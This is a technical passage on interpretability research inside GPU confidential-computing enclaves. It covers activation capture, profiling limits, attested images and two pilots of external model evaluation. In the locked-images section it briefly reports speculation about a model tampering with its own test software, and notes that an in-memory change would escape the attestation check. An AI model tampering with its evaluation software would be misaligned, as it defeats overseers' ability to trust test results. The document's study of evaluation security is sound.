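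The researcher can avoid storing activations by training the autoencoder while the model runs and discarding the activations after use. An autoencoder with 100,000 features for one layer of GLM-5.1 has about 1.2 billion weights. At 16 bytes per weight, training it would take about 20 GB, which fits in the free memory of one H200. Another 10 GB would hold activations for about 800,000 tokens, so the program could shuffle them before use. But anyone who later wants a different autoencoder has to run the model on the whole dataset again.

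Attention patterns are the worst case because their size grows with the square of the prompt's length. Each attention head has its own pattern, which records how much each token draws on every earlier token. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with 128 heads each, so at 2 bytes per value, its patterns for one prompt of 8,000 tokens would take 126 × 128 × 8,000² × 2 bytes, or about 2 TB. Half of those values are always zero, because tokens can't draw on later ones, and leaving them out reduces the total to 1 TB. The residual stream for the same prompt takes 33 GB. With the heads divided among eight GPUs, the patterns would take 13 seconds to copy out, and those for a prompt twice as long would take four times that. GLM-5.1 would produce less data on long prompts, because its sparse attention lets each token draw on only a selection of earlier ones.

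Normal inference never stores these patterns, because engines use FlashAttention, which computes attention in small blocks and discards the scores as it goes. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that saves the queries and keys, the two sets of vectors from which the model computes attention, and later recalculates the patterns for chosen heads. For the Llama example, all the queries and keys would take about 35 GB, compared with 1 TB for the patterns. Researchers often need even less. To detect malicious instructions hidden in a prompt, one of the paper's examples uses 41 heads of a small model and only the last token's query.

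### The Pour Demain and Tinfoil test

Pour Demain and Tinfoil tested vLLM-Lens with GLM-5.1 in an enclave with eight H200s. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, confidential mode added 33 to 38% to the run time, compared with 5 to 7% for ordinary inference. They then repeated the test without vLLM-Lens to find the cause.

| Set-up | Normal | Confidential | Added time | Added time for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
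| vLLM with CUDA graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| vLLM in eager mode | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| vLLM-Lens, which needs eager mode | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

McCann-Sayles and Verma give GLM-5.1's percentages in brackets beside the main ones, so the times in seconds appear to come from another model, which they don't name. The range "33 to 38%" probably combines one figure from each model. If so, GLM-5.1 took 33.4% longer in confidential mode, which reduced its throughput by a quarter.

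Eager mode explains nearly all of the unnamed model's overhead. Even without vLLM-Lens, the model in eager mode took 33.1% longer in confidential mode, and vLLM-Lens's own code added about five percentage points. Some of those five points may be noise, because in normal operation the run with vLLM-Lens was slightly faster than the one without. GLM-5.1 probably behaves the same way, since its overhead also jumped when vLLM-Lens forced it into eager mode, but this is an inference because GLM-5.1 had no eager-mode run without vLLM-Lens.

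Eager mode slowed the unnamed model more than confidential mode did. The slowest set-up in the table took 1.72 seconds longer than the fastest, of which eager mode added 1.14 seconds, confidential mode 0.53 and vLLM-Lens 0.05. With confidential mode off, eager mode made the model 3.6 times slower.

A researcher choosing between an enclave and an ordinary server can expect the same tool to take 33 to 38% longer in the enclave. For estimating how long an experiment will take, the comparison with ordinary inference is more useful. Ordinary inference was 4.9 times faster, so a day's work at that speed would take almost five days.

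These figures could change a good deal under other conditions. McCann-Sayles and Verma don't report how many requests ran at once or how many times they repeated each test. A large batch should reduce the overhead of eager mode, while a Blackwell server could increase it because its kernel launches are slower.

### Recording activations inside a CUDA graph

A CUDA graph can't run Python, but it can include an instruction to copy an array within GPU memory. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes DMI-Lib, a tool that uses such copies to record activations. At each recording point, a small GPU function copies the activations into a reserved buffer, and inference continues. A separate CPU thread empties the buffer in large batches.

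In tests of normal operation with seven recording points in every layer, DMI-Lib slowed models of 4 to 14 billion parameters by 0.4 to 6.8%, while ordinary PyTorch hooks slowed them by 34 to 60%.

This design should suit confidential mode because it keeps CUDA graphs and its separate thread can wait for a blocking copy without holding up the scheduler, much like the worker thread in CC-aware engines. Other parts would probably need changes. DMI-Lib copies data into pinned memory, which is slow in confidential mode. Its GPU code also writes short notices into memory that the CPU constantly checks. A GPU in confidential mode can't write directly to the VM's private memory, so those notices would have to reach the CPU another way.

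The buffer would also empty at about a fifth of the normal speed. When Yu and colleagues recorded everything, including attention patterns, the data exceeded the capacity of even an unencrypted link, and runs took 6.7 to 8.3 times as long. When the buffer fills up, DMI-Lib either pauses the model or stops recording some requests, depending on the user's choice. Pausing is safer for research, because the unrecorded requests may follow a pattern that biases the results.

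vLLM Hook, an IBM tool, has already made the change from hooks to graphs. Yu and colleagues tested an earlier version that relied on hooks, and found that it took five to eight times as long per token as plain vLLM, even at one request per second. The version that Ko and colleagues released in November 2026 records and steers activations inside CUDA graphs by default. It still accepts ordinary hooks, but only in eager mode.

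Steering inside a graph can go wrong because the graph always reads from the memory addresses in its recording. If the program has since freed that memory, the model may use old data. *PreFT* (2026), which describes a fine-tuning method that edits activations, avoids this with a permanent buffer that marks which tokens to change. The marks can change from one step to the next while the graph stays the same.

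### Limiting eager mode to the hooked layers

Some experiments need ordinary Python in the middle of a run, for example to try an analysis that nobody has yet written as a GPU function. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest running only the hooked layers in eager mode and leaving the rest in CUDA graphs, but they have not built this.

SGLang now has a mechanism that could do it. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) explains how to mark a function that must run eagerly. While recording, SGLang closes the current graph when it reaches that function, runs the function, and starts a new graph. Each replay alternates between graphs and ordinary code. The mechanism is also available as a separate library for research programs.

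By a rough estimate, running only one layer in eager mode could avoid most of the slowdown. In the Pour Demain and Tinfoil test, eager mode added 1.62 seconds to the unnamed model's confidential run, which took 0.494 seconds with graphs. If the model had 80 layers and each contributed equally to the added time, running one of them eagerly would add about 0.02 seconds. The hook's own copy would add a little more.

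Even many breaks in the graph may be tolerable. LMSYS timed GPT-OSS-120B reading prompts on four GPUs outside confidential mode. An unbroken graph was 1.93 times as fast as eager mode, and a graph with breaks was 1.70 times as fast, so the graph with breaks saved about 85% as much time. The loss would be larger in confidential mode, where each additional piece of the graph needs its own slow command. At Asad and Grunseid's minimum of 12 microseconds per command, breaking GLM-5.1's graph at all 78 layers would add about 0.9 milliseconds per token, not counting the hooks' own commands and copies.

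### Analysing activations on the GPU

The remaining delay comes from moving data to the CPU, and a program can avoid most of it by analyzing the activations on the GPU. Undercurrent currently copies activations to main memory and runs its probes there, but Khatri plans a version that stays on the GPU.

Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) built such a system for vLLM in *OrigaMI*. It turns probes, steering and sparse autoencoders into GPU functions and records them in the same CUDA graph as the model. They surveyed 20 published interpretability methods and found that a few building blocks covered all of them. The researcher specifies which layers to read or change, at what point in the layer, and under what condition.

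One of OrigaMI's examples makes a model refuse certain requests. It compares the activations at layer 12 with a reference vector and, if they are similar enough, adds a "refusal" vector at layers 15 to 23. If the CPU made that decision, the GPU would have to stop partway through every step and wait for a reply over the encrypted path. OrigaMI instead keeps the result of the comparison in GPU memory, where the later layers can read it.

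To record attention patterns, OrigaMI uses a modified FlashAttention that saves only the scores above a chosen threshold. Most tokens attend strongly to only a few others, so this could greatly reduce the data to be stored. The reduction depends on the threshold, and a researcher studying many weak connections would lose those scores.

Sparse autoencoders can also reduce the data. They represent each token's activations with a small number of active features, so a program can send out only those. If 64 features were active and each took six bytes to store its index and strength, a token would take 384 bytes instead of 12,288. However, the autoencoder discards some information, and nobody can recover it later without running the model again.

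A probe reduces the data most, turning 12,288 bytes per token for one layer of GLM-5.1 into a single score of perhaps four bytes. The engine already copies each new token back to the CPU, so the score could be included in the same copy and add almost no time. This works only once the researcher knows what to look for. The researcher could first store full activations for a few thousand prompts and train a probe on them, then run the probe on the GPU for the rest of the evaluation.

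## Profiling, debugging and logging without visibility

Research code rarely works the first time, so researchers have to find out why it was slow or gave a wrong result before changing it and trying again. Confidential mode makes the cause harder to find because several tools for examining a GPU could also reveal what it is processing.

### The usual tools

The most basic tool is a shell, a command line that lets the researcher inspect files and watch a program as it runs. Programs also write logs, and when one crashes, the system can save a dump, a copy of some or all of the memory at that moment. A debugger, such as NVIDIA's cuda-gdb, pauses a program so the researcher can look at its variables.

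Researchers use profilers to find out why a program is slow. NVIDIA's Nsight Systems records a trace, or timeline, of the CPU's commands and the kernels the GPU ran. Nsight Compute examines individual kernels more closely by running each one several times and collecting different measurements on each pass (*KEET*, 2026).

Many of these measurements come from performance counters, circuits in the GPU that count events. *Penrose* (2025) lists some from NVIDIA's A100, including one that counts the cycles in which the matrix-multiplication units were active. For the H100, *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (2026) lists 2,785 raw counters and about 236,000 metrics that software can calculate from them. The paper also uses counters to find what limits the speed of FlashAttention-3 when a model is generating text.

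Counter values depend on what the GPU is doing, so they can leak information even though they don't contain weights or prompts. *NVBleed* (2025) cites eight earlier studies in which this happened, and describes a counter that records how many bytes a GPU has received over NVLink. When a model runs on several GPUs, that number grows with every token, so an operator who could read it might estimate the length of a researcher's prompts.

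On ordinary machines, NVIDIA's drivers let only administrators read the GPU's performance counters by default, because of a security vulnerability. An enclave is meant to keep data from the machine's administrators too, so confidential mode disables the counters for everyone, including software inside the enclave. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, it also disables JTAG, a hardware debugging connection, and limits the server's management controller to basic information about the card's health.

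| Tool | What it normally shows | In full confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Performance counters | How busy each part of the GPU is | Disabled |
| Nsight Compute | Detailed measurements of one kernel | Unsupported |
| Nsight Systems | A timeline of the CPU and GPU | The GPU part turns itself off |
| CUDA event timers | The time between two points in the GPU's work | Unsupported, and can return negative times |
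| cuda-gdb | The variables of a paused GPU program | Unsupported on the H100 in 2024 |
| GPU crash dumps | The GPU's state after a failure | Supported on the H100 in 2024 |
| Shell and program logs | Files, running programs and error messages | Available if the approved software includes them |

Sources conflict on whether Nsight Systems works under confidential computing. NVIDIA's release notes for the H100 (2024) list the profiler's GPU trace as supported, along with CUPTI, the interface profilers use to collect data. But Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that both kinds of tracing were automatically disabled on a B200, which they describe as a deliberate measure to protect data. The 2024 list doesn't distinguish full confidential mode from the developer variant, devtools mode, so it may apply only to the latter. For Protected PCIe, the eight-GPU mode on Hopper, NVIDIA stated in August 2025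 that Nsight profiling was unsupported. A researcher with a large model on Hopper therefore has even fewer official tools than one with a small model on a single GPU.

### Timers that return wrong answers

CUDA events are the usual way to time work on a GPU. The program puts one marker in the queue before an operation and another after it. The GPU records the time when it reaches each marker, and a CUDA function returns the difference. In confidential mode, that function can return negative durations.

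A wrong timing measurement is more dangerous than a missing one because the program may keep running without an error. Suppose an autotuner is choosing between versions of a GPU function that take 20, 25 and 40 microseconds. If the timer reports −5 microseconds for the slowest version, the autotuner will pick it, and the researcher may then wrongly blame encryption for the slowdown. The choice can also slightly change the model's activations, because versions that add the same numbers in a different order round them differently.

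Asad and Grunseid say NVIDIA disabled the timer to prevent attackers from learning about a program through its timing. That is probably not the whole explanation, because code inside the enclave can still read another clock on the GPU, which Asad and Grunseid used to time their own tests. NVIDIA says it may enable the timing function in a future release, so the restriction may be temporary.

Blackwell GPUs have a newer, hardware-based way to record when kernels start and finish. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for CUPTI, this method did not work in confidential mode when it first appeared in CUDA 12.8, but NVIDIA expected to remove the limitation.

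### Devtools mode

Devtools mode unblocks the GPU's performance counters but keeps the encrypted path, so delays should be much the same as in full confidential mode. In its announcement of confidential computing on the H100, NVIDIA describes devtools as a partial mode with "security protections disabled".

In full confidential mode, the driver blocks all work until the attestation software or the user marks the GPU as ready. Devtools mode sets this mark automatically, so a program can start without any check. But if a model owner requests an attestation report, the report identifies devtools mode and the check fails. An owner who releases the decryption key only after a successful check would never send real weights to a GPU in this mode.

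The owner could make an exception, but would then be putting the weights on a GPU whose protections are off. Devtools mode is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are not secret. A researcher also can't switch to it halfway through a run to investigate a problem, because the switch would erase the GPU's memory.

NVIDIA presents devtools mode as its way of supporting performance debugging, but its *Known Issues* for Nsight Compute rules out profiling in "any Confidential Computing mode". These statements mostly concern different tools. In its H100 announcement, NVIDIA promises that devtools mode will run Nsight Systems' trace, which shows when each kernel ran, but doesn't promise Nsight Compute's measurements of what happened inside each kernel.

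Some inconsistency remains, because a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Is "CC mode = on" available?* says devtools mode opens the counters that profilers need, and Nsight Compute is one of those profilers. The most likely explanation is that the GPU exposes the counters but NVIDIA has not adapted Nsight Compute to the mode. Other software might be able to read them through CUPTI.

For an open model, this is only an inconvenience. Kernels do their arithmetic at nearly the same speed in either mode, so a researcher can study them with Nsight Compute on an ordinary GPU, then use devtools mode to look for delays between the CPU and GPU. With a closed model, the researcher can't run the same kernels elsewhere without knowing the model's layer sizes, so the owner's staff would have to disclose those sizes or do the profiling themselves.

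Tracing also slows a program down. Asad and Grunseid had to turn on a "GPU debug mode", probably devtools mode, to time individual commands. They used runs in this mode only to see where the time went, and they measured the model's speed in separate runs.

### Measurements that still work

Wall-clock timing still works in full confidential mode. A researcher can measure tokens per second for a whole run, then remove or change one part of the program and measure again. This is slow but needs no special access to the GPU.

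To time an operation more closely, researchers can have code on the GPU read the global timer, which Asad and Grunseid used in place of CUDA events. This requires adding instructions to read the timer before and after the operation, which is easy in a custom GPU function but hard in a closed library.

CPU-side tools also keep working. They can list a program's system calls, count its calls to a particular library and show which functions use the most CPU time. When Asad and Grunseid ran a small model in vLLM, confidential mode made each step 50% longer, but the encryption library used only 0.5% of the CPU's time. In a test that only made large copies, the same library kept one core about 77% busy. By comparing the two results, they ruled out the encryption calculations as the cause of vLLM's slowdown without any data from inside the GPU.

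The GPU still reports its overall utilization and power use, but these figures can mislead. Earlier programs can leave a GPU in a bad state in which it reports 100% utilization and draws more power but does less work. Asad and Grunseid therefore advise rebooting before every measurement.

Paired runs give the clearest evidence. Asad and Grunseid ran each test twice on the same GPUs and disks, once with the confidential protections on and once with them off, so any difference beyond normal variation had to come from the protections. A researcher studying a closed model can't do this alone, because the unprotected run would expose the weights to the machine's operator. The model's owner would have to do the unprotected run on its own hardware.

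The driver sometimes has to replace an encryption key, and all traffic that uses the key stops during the replacement. NVIDIA notes that applications can't see this directly, but CUPTI has been able to record it since CUDA 12.9. But if CUPTI's tracing turns itself off in full confidential mode, as it did on Asad and Grunseid's system, the researcher sees only an unexplained pause.

### Tracing a slowdown to 1,138 small copies

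Yin and Wang at Phala applied these methods to Qwen3.6-27B, running it in vLLM on one B300 with 128 requests at a time. Confidential mode cut throughput from 5,070 to 3,729 tokens per second and lengthened each step from 21.5 to 30.2 milliseconds.

After ruling out the GPU's arithmetic and kernel launches with the tests described earlier, they profiled vLLM in both modes with PyTorch's profiler, which records how long each operation takes as seen from the CPU. They grouped the copy operations by the part of the program that requested them. The last column below is the added time per call multiplied by the number of calls.

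| Type of copy | Calls | Normal | Confidential | Total added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocate new memory, then copy to the GPU | 1,138 | 31.7 µs | 1,389 µs | 1,545 ms |
| Copy into memory already allocated | 2,628 | 25.1 µs | 31.0 µs | 16 ms |
| Copy while preparing the model's inputs | 260 | 18.2 µs | 18.4 µs | Under 1 ms |
| Copy in the attention code | 192 | 27.0 µs | 27.8 µs | Under 1 ms |

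Yin and Wang's figure for the total slowdown, 1,561 milliseconds, is within a millisecond of the sum of the last column, so it may be only the increase in copying time and not an independent measurement of the whole run. Their other figures still suggest that the copies in the first row caused most of the slowdown. vLLM made six of these slow copies in each step, which at 1.36 milliseconds each would account for about 8.1 of the measured 8.7-millisecond increase.

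The profile showed which calls the CPU was waiting in, but not why they took so long. To find out, Yin and Wang tried five changes to vLLM, each aimed at one possible cause. The most successful, combining two of the small copies, saved only 1.0 millisecond per step. Changing how vLLM scheduled its work saved much more time, which suggested that the copies were waiting for other transfers.

This investigation required an open model, an ordinary run for comparison and the freedom to keep changing the engine. A researcher with a closed model might have only the confidential column of the table. That column would still be a useful clue, since 1.4 milliseconds is suspiciously long for copying a few bytes.

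### Logs, errors and crash dumps

When a program fails, its error messages may not identify the cause. In the forum thread mentioned above, a user turned on full confidential mode on an H800, and the driver reported "Invalid data passed" and could not start the GPU. Later messages in the log listed the GPU as unsupported. Yin and Wang had a similar problem when an outdated record in Fabric Manager, the operator's software for connecting GPUs, caused a memory-mapping error inside the confidential VM. A researcher working in the VM can't inspect the operator's software, and the operator can't see inside the VM, so they may have to share what each observes to find such a fault.

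Adding more logging to the driver is only partly possible. Gu and colleagues studied the system by adding measurements to NVIDIA's kernel driver, the only open-source component, and had to make informed guesses about some of the parts they couldn't test.

The model's owner may want to review every log that leaves the enclave. A routine error about mismatched array sizes can reveal the width of a layer, and a PyTorch profile can show how many layers the model has. Stealing the weights through ordinary logs would be much harder. If a program hid weights in logs limited to 10 MB a day, copying Kimi K3's 1.56 TB would take more than 400 years.

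Crash dumps are far more dangerous because they can be so large. If a server splits a model evenly among eight GPUs, a full dump of one GPU's memory would contain about an eighth of the weights. An owner should therefore keep dumps inside the enclave or turn them off, even though this removes some of the best evidence about a crash.

Letting the owner read the logs can expose prompts that the researcher wants to keep private. Trask and colleagues built their pilot for such prompts. As a compromise, both sides can agree in advance on a short list of error codes and numbers that the program may send out. This protects both sides' secrets, but a code such as "failed at step 4" may not be enough to find a bug.

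Some failures, such as running out of counter values for encrypted copies, also require restarting the whole confidential VM. If the driver shuts down completely, the GPU needs a reset before it can set up a new encrypted session. A restart takes up to half an hour with a model the size of Kimi K3. It also erases anything held only in memory, so the program needs to save its logs to an encrypted disk as it runs.

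### Rehearsing on an open model

The practical response is to do most of the debugging outside the enclave, on an open model, and to use the protected model only for the final run. A researcher could do this in stages:

1. Run the program on an ordinary GPU with an open model, using every available tool.
2. Run it in devtools mode to find operations that the encrypted path makes slow.
3. Run it in full confidential mode, still with the open model, to check the timers, logs and restart procedure.
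4. Run it on the protected model.

Researchers who skipped the middle stages would miss many bugs, because some CUDA functions fail only in confidential mode. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list dozens of these functions, including those that pin existing memory and some that copy two- and three-dimensional arrays. Eleven of NVIDIA's sample programs are expected to fail. In Protected PCIe, one method of synchronizing several GPUs stops with an "illegal address" error, which a researcher could easily mistake for a bug in the program.

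Other differences produce no error. CUDA has a feature that lets one kernel start before the previous one has finished. In confidential mode, programs that use it should still give correct results, but the kernels may not overlap as expected, and only a speed test would reveal this.

Even a full rehearsal can't catch bugs that depend on the protected model. Its layers may have different names or sizes, or it may need more memory than the open model did. The most serious bugs for research return plausible but wrong numbers, as the faulty hook does in Khatri's example.

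Checks built into the program can catch some of these errors. A program that records the residual stream after the last layer can apply the model's final calculations to that data and check that the result matches the model's output. To test steering, it can add a vector of zeros, which should leave the output unchanged. Each check needs to report only whether it passed, so it reveals almost nothing about the model.

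## Fixed, attested software and research code that keeps changing

No rehearsal catches every bug, and fixing one on the protected model means changing the program. An attestation covers one exact program, but a researcher may want to run twenty slightly different versions in a day to read another layer, correct a mistake or follow up a surprising result.

Tinfoil (2026) uses the term "verifiable clean room" for an enclave that an auditor and an AI company share. The two agree on a workload in advance, each keeps its inputs private, and both get proof of exactly what ran. This suits an evaluation whose code is finished. In exploratory research, the next experiment depends on the last result, so they would have to agree again after every change to the code.

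Even changing a script to record layer 41 instead of layer 40 produces a new measurement, which doesn't show how small the edit was. To find that out, someone has to compare the two versions of the code.

### What one edit takes

In the strictest arrangement, the research code is part of the image that the confidential VM loads, along with the operating system, drivers, libraries and other programs. The times below assume a server running Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

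| Stage | What happens | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Build | A build server packages the changed code into a new image | A few minutes |
| Measurement | The build server hashes the image so that verifiers know what value to expect | 20 seconds for 20 GB |
| Publication | The build server sends the image or its hash to the other party or a public log | Seconds |
| Review and approval | Both sides read the change and accept it | Up to 27 minutes on a joint call, possibly days by email |
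| Restart | The operator starts a new confidential VM | A few minutes |
| Attestation | The VM proves what it has loaded, and the owner releases the key to the weights | 2 to 3 seconds |
| Reload | The engine loads the weights and prepares to run | 20 to 30 minutes |

The best measurements are of attestation time. *OpenPcc* (2026), which describes an open-source system for running language models in enclaves, timed 100 attestations of a confidential VM with one H100. Each took about 2.0 seconds, or 3.3 from a cold start, including calls to Intel's and NVIDIA's verification services. The user's checks on the result took 1.5 milliseconds.

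The review time comes from a 2024 pilot that Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Two organisations took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to prepare, approve and run one small evaluation, of which the computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The other 27 minutes included preparation, so the review itself was shorter. But everyone was on the same call, and the program only ran GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on five rows of data. A reviewer would probably need longer for code that reads the internals of a valuable model.

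The hashing time assumes the earlier figure of about 1 GB/s per CPU core, and the reload time is the earlier estimate for K3. The times for building, publication and restarting are assumptions, because neither pilot described below reports them.

The stages together take about an hour, so a researcher can test roughly eight edits in a working day. If the reviewers answer the next morning, a researcher with one week of access can test only about five edits in total. Submitting several variants for approval together would help, unless one depends on another's result. With a small model that loads in seconds, the review takes up most of the time.

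### Locked images

A measurement describes the software as the VM loaded it, so it can mislead if the software changes afterward. In their report on a 2026 pilot, Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that runs an SSH server, which lets people log in remotely. An administrator could log in and change the code after the other party has checked the signed hash.

Designers therefore remove the means of making changes. *OpenPcc*'s image has no SSH, shell, privileged account or package manager, and the only way in is a network port that accepts prompts and attestation requests. A locked image usually also has a read-only system disk. One way to enforce this is dm-verity, the tamper-detection system mentioned earlier, which stores a tree of hashes covering every block of the disk. The measurement includes the hash at the top of the tree. The operating system checks each block against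 the tree whenever a program reads it, so an altered file causes an error instead of running.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that an enclave could restrain a model that tries to tamper with its own test software, because the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop immediately. But in ordinary attestation, the hardware doesn't keep checking the program after it has loaded, which is why their SSH example is a problem. A read-only disk would block changes to stored files, but a program altered in memory could keep running under its old measurement.

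Researchers using a locked image lose many everyday conveniences, in addition to the profilers that confidential mode disables. Nobody can open a shell to see why a file is missing, and adding a forgotten Python library requires a new image.

Google's Confidential Space, the system behind the 2026 pilot, offers two images to ease this. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images*, the production image locks out the operator. The debug image, which is for data that isn't secret, allows SSH, gives the operator full control and keeps the VM running after the program ends. Google Cloud suggests diagnosing problems on the debug image and then switching to production, where a program can still send its messages to a log.

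An owner must make sure that the real weights never reach the debug image. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* describes a field in the attestation that shows which image is running. The owner's policy can require the production value, but the owner has to remember to include this condition. NCC Group (2025), a security company that reviewed Confidential Space, warned that customers connecting it to Amazon's cloud might leave out a similar check. A program on the debug image could then get access meant for production.

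The locked software also changes even when the researcher changes nothing. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space release notes* lists new images on May 20 and June 24, 2026. An owner who has approved one exact image has to approve the next one or keep using an old version that may have known security flaws. The owner could face this choice several times during a project lasting several months.

### Reproducible builds

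A matching measurement shows that the enclave loaded the expected image, but not which source code produced it. Reproducible builds make this checkable because the developer publishes the source and exact build instructions, and anyone who follows them gets an identical image with the same hash. Trask and colleagues point out that a reviewer need not rebuild the image personally. A single person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted image.

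An ordinary Ubuntu system is hard to rebuild with an identical hash. The installer downloads the package versions available that day, writes the current time into files, and gives the machine and its disks random identifiers. It also generates caches and startup files whose contents can depend on the order in which programs ran. Two people who follow the same instructions therefore get systems that behave alike but have different hashes. A developer can fix each of these problems, for example by using a dated snapshot of the package archive and setting every timestamp to the same value. But a full installation contains hundreds of packages, and a single difference in any of them changes the measurement. A small image with only the necessary programs is much easier to reproduce and review.

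GPU software makes this harder because parts of NVIDIA's driver are closed source. A developer can put the same binary into every build, which keeps the hash stable, but reviewers have to trust NVIDIA about what the binary does. They also have to trust the CPU's manufacturer about its internal firmware. Trask and colleagues consider that less serious, since every user of a given CPU gets the same firmware and an operator can't alter it to attack one customer.

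*OpenPcc* compares six earlier designs for private AI services, including those of Apple, Google and Anthropic, and finds none that an outsider could rebuild completely and run as a full service. Apple publishes its finished images but only some of the source code. Three academic prototypes are reproducible but cover only part of a working service.

*OpenPcc* presents its system as the first to close this gap, but the prototype's checks may be weaker than the design. The security analysis relies on measurements of the VM's firmware, operating system and application code. The paper's list of the prototype client's checks includes only the firmware measurement. If the client checks nothing else in the VM's software, someone could edit a Python script without causing a mismatch. A model owner therefore needs to know which software layers a measurement covers, as well as whether it matches.

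### Transparency logs

A transparency log is a public record that anyone can add to but nobody can alter undetected. Tinfoil (2025) uses one to release updates without asking each customer to approve them. When a developer submits new code, GitHub automatically compiles it and publishes the program and its measurement to a log run by Sigstore. A customer's software then checks that the enclave is genuine and that its measurement appears in the log.

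This is fast enough for frequent edits because no person has to act before a new version runs. The log makes it hard to give one customer a secretly altered program, since the altered version would either be missing from the log or visible there to everyone. But harmful versions can be logged too, so a script that copied out the weights would pass the check if its author had published it.

Tinfoil also publishes its source code, but doing so wouldn't suit work on a closed model. The researcher's code might reveal a secret test, and the names and sizes of the layers it reads might reveal the model's design. The researcher and the model's owner could publish only hashes of the code and exchange the source privately. Outsiders could then confirm which versions existed and when, but not what they did.

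### Approving scripts instead of images

Keeping the measured image unchanged saves the most time. The image can include a program that accepts scripts, and the owner can then approve each script without a new build or measurement. If the model stays in GPU memory, the researcher also avoids the restart and the reload, which together take about half of the hour.

PySyft is an open-source Python library from the nonprofit OpenMined. The enclave starts with PySyft already installed, and each party then uploads its code and data. PySyft runs the code only after both parties have approved it.

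The drawback is that the hardware now measures only the base image, so PySyft itself has to stop unapproved code. A bug in its approval system could expose the weights without changing the measurement.

On Intel machines, the base image can restore part of the hardware's record. TDX has registers that software in the VM can add to but can't set to a value of its choice. Before running a script, the base software can update a register like this:

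new value = hash(old value, hash of the script)

The next attestation report includes a value calculated from the scripts the software has recorded, in order. An owner with a list of the approved scripts can repeat the calculation on that list, and the two values match only if the software recorded those scripts in that order. This check depends on the base software recording every script it runs.

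Keeping the model loaded is difficult when the script needs activations. A hook runs in the same process as the model, and NVIDIA's eight-GPU mode for Hopper doesn't support CUDA's usual way of sharing GPU memory with a second process. The base software would therefore have to load each script into the running engine. A crash in the script could also crash the engine, and the researcher would then have to wait for the weights to reload.

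Some edits need no new code. A general program could read the layer number, the steering vector and the probe's weights from a data file, so switching from layer 40 to layer 41 wouldn't change the program. OrigaMI's building blocks, described earlier, would suit this approach, but the researcher could run only experiments that the blocks can express. The owner would also have to check which settings are safe, since returning every activation reveals much more than returning one probe score.

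### Allow-listed functions

When both parties must approve all the code, each has to show the other how its software works. Trask and colleagues propose a way to hide some of the code. Any program consists of smaller functions, and the most basic ones, such as adding two arrays, contain no trade secrets. The parties can agree on a list of basic functions that can't send data out of the enclave. A tool called syft-restrict then confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on the list.

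The same check could speed up research. If an edit uses only listed functions, a program could approve it in seconds without a person reading it. But researchers probably could not use custom GPU functions or many existing interpretability tools until someone had reviewed them.

The list of permitted operations doesn't protect the weights by itself. A script that uses only permitted array operations could copy a row of weights into the array it returns. It wouldn't need to open a network connection, because the approved system would deliver the weights as part of the result. The owner therefore also has to limit the size and type of the results, for instance to one score per prompt.

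### Mock models

A mock is a stand-in with the same interface as the secret model or dataset but invented contents. Researchers can write and test code freely on the mock, then ask for approval once the code works. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 project in which the video platform Dailymotion gave outside researchers mock data, reviewed their finished code, and ran it on real data about the platform's recommendations.

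Testing with a mock can catch an array with the wrong shape, but a mock doesn't reproduce the real model's behavior. A probe may work on invented activations and fail on real ones, and the researcher learns this only after the code has been approved. Ideas for the next experiment also usually come from real results. A mock detailed enough for interpretability work would have to include the model's layer names and sizes, which the owner may want to keep secret.

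### Periodic audits

The owner could instead let edits run immediately and have reviewers read them in batches, for example once a week. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly recommends checking whole AI companies through periodic in-depth reviews, extra reviews after major changes, and automatic monitoring in between, because an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

For a model's weights, this means detecting a theft after it has happened. A contract may let the owner punish the thief, but nobody can take back the copy. A strict limit on output, like the 10 MB a day considered earlier for logs, would keep a malicious script from removing more than a tiny part of the weights before a weekly review. The script could still send out smaller secrets within that limit, such as the model's layer sizes or the key that decrypts the stored weights.

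An owner could combine these methods. Scripts that use only listed functions and return a few numbers could run immediately and be reviewed together each week. A person would review anything that returned activations or used new functions before it ran. A researcher might then get most results within minutes and wait an hour or more only for unusual requests. Neither pilot tested this combination, since both required each party to approve the code before it ran.

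### The 2024 pilot with GPT-2

OpenMined ran the 2024 pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute to test whether two organisations could evaluate a model together without either seeing the other's secrets. GPT-2, a public model, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential questions.

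Each side kept its asset on its own servers and provided a mock version. The enclave was on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an H100. A researcher wrote the evaluation using the mocks and submitted it with rules about its inputs, its outputs and how it could run. Both organisations then approved and signed the code. The real assets were sent to the enclave over an encrypted connection, and the enclave shut down after delivering the result.

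Transferring the assets, running the model and returning the result took only about 4% of the 28 minutes. Beers and Toner say more loosely that the evaluation took under two hours once the assets were in the enclave. Both figures can be true, but 28 minutes gives a better idea of the work.

The pilot left two problems for a real evaluation. The outside researcher could see GPT-2's full architecture, which the owner of a private model would want to prevent. Anthropic had access to the institute's evaluation code, though not its questions. In a long research project, each code edit sent for approval would show the developer a little more about how the evaluator tests the model.

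### The 2026 pilot with Gemini

The next pilot used assets that were actually secret. Google DeepMind announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) that outsiders had tested its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model on private prompts. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, ran one test with prompts from MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another test with its own prompts about harmful content in the Singaporean context.

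The pilot used a confidential VM with one H100 on Google's cloud. Trask and colleagues describe the general procedure:

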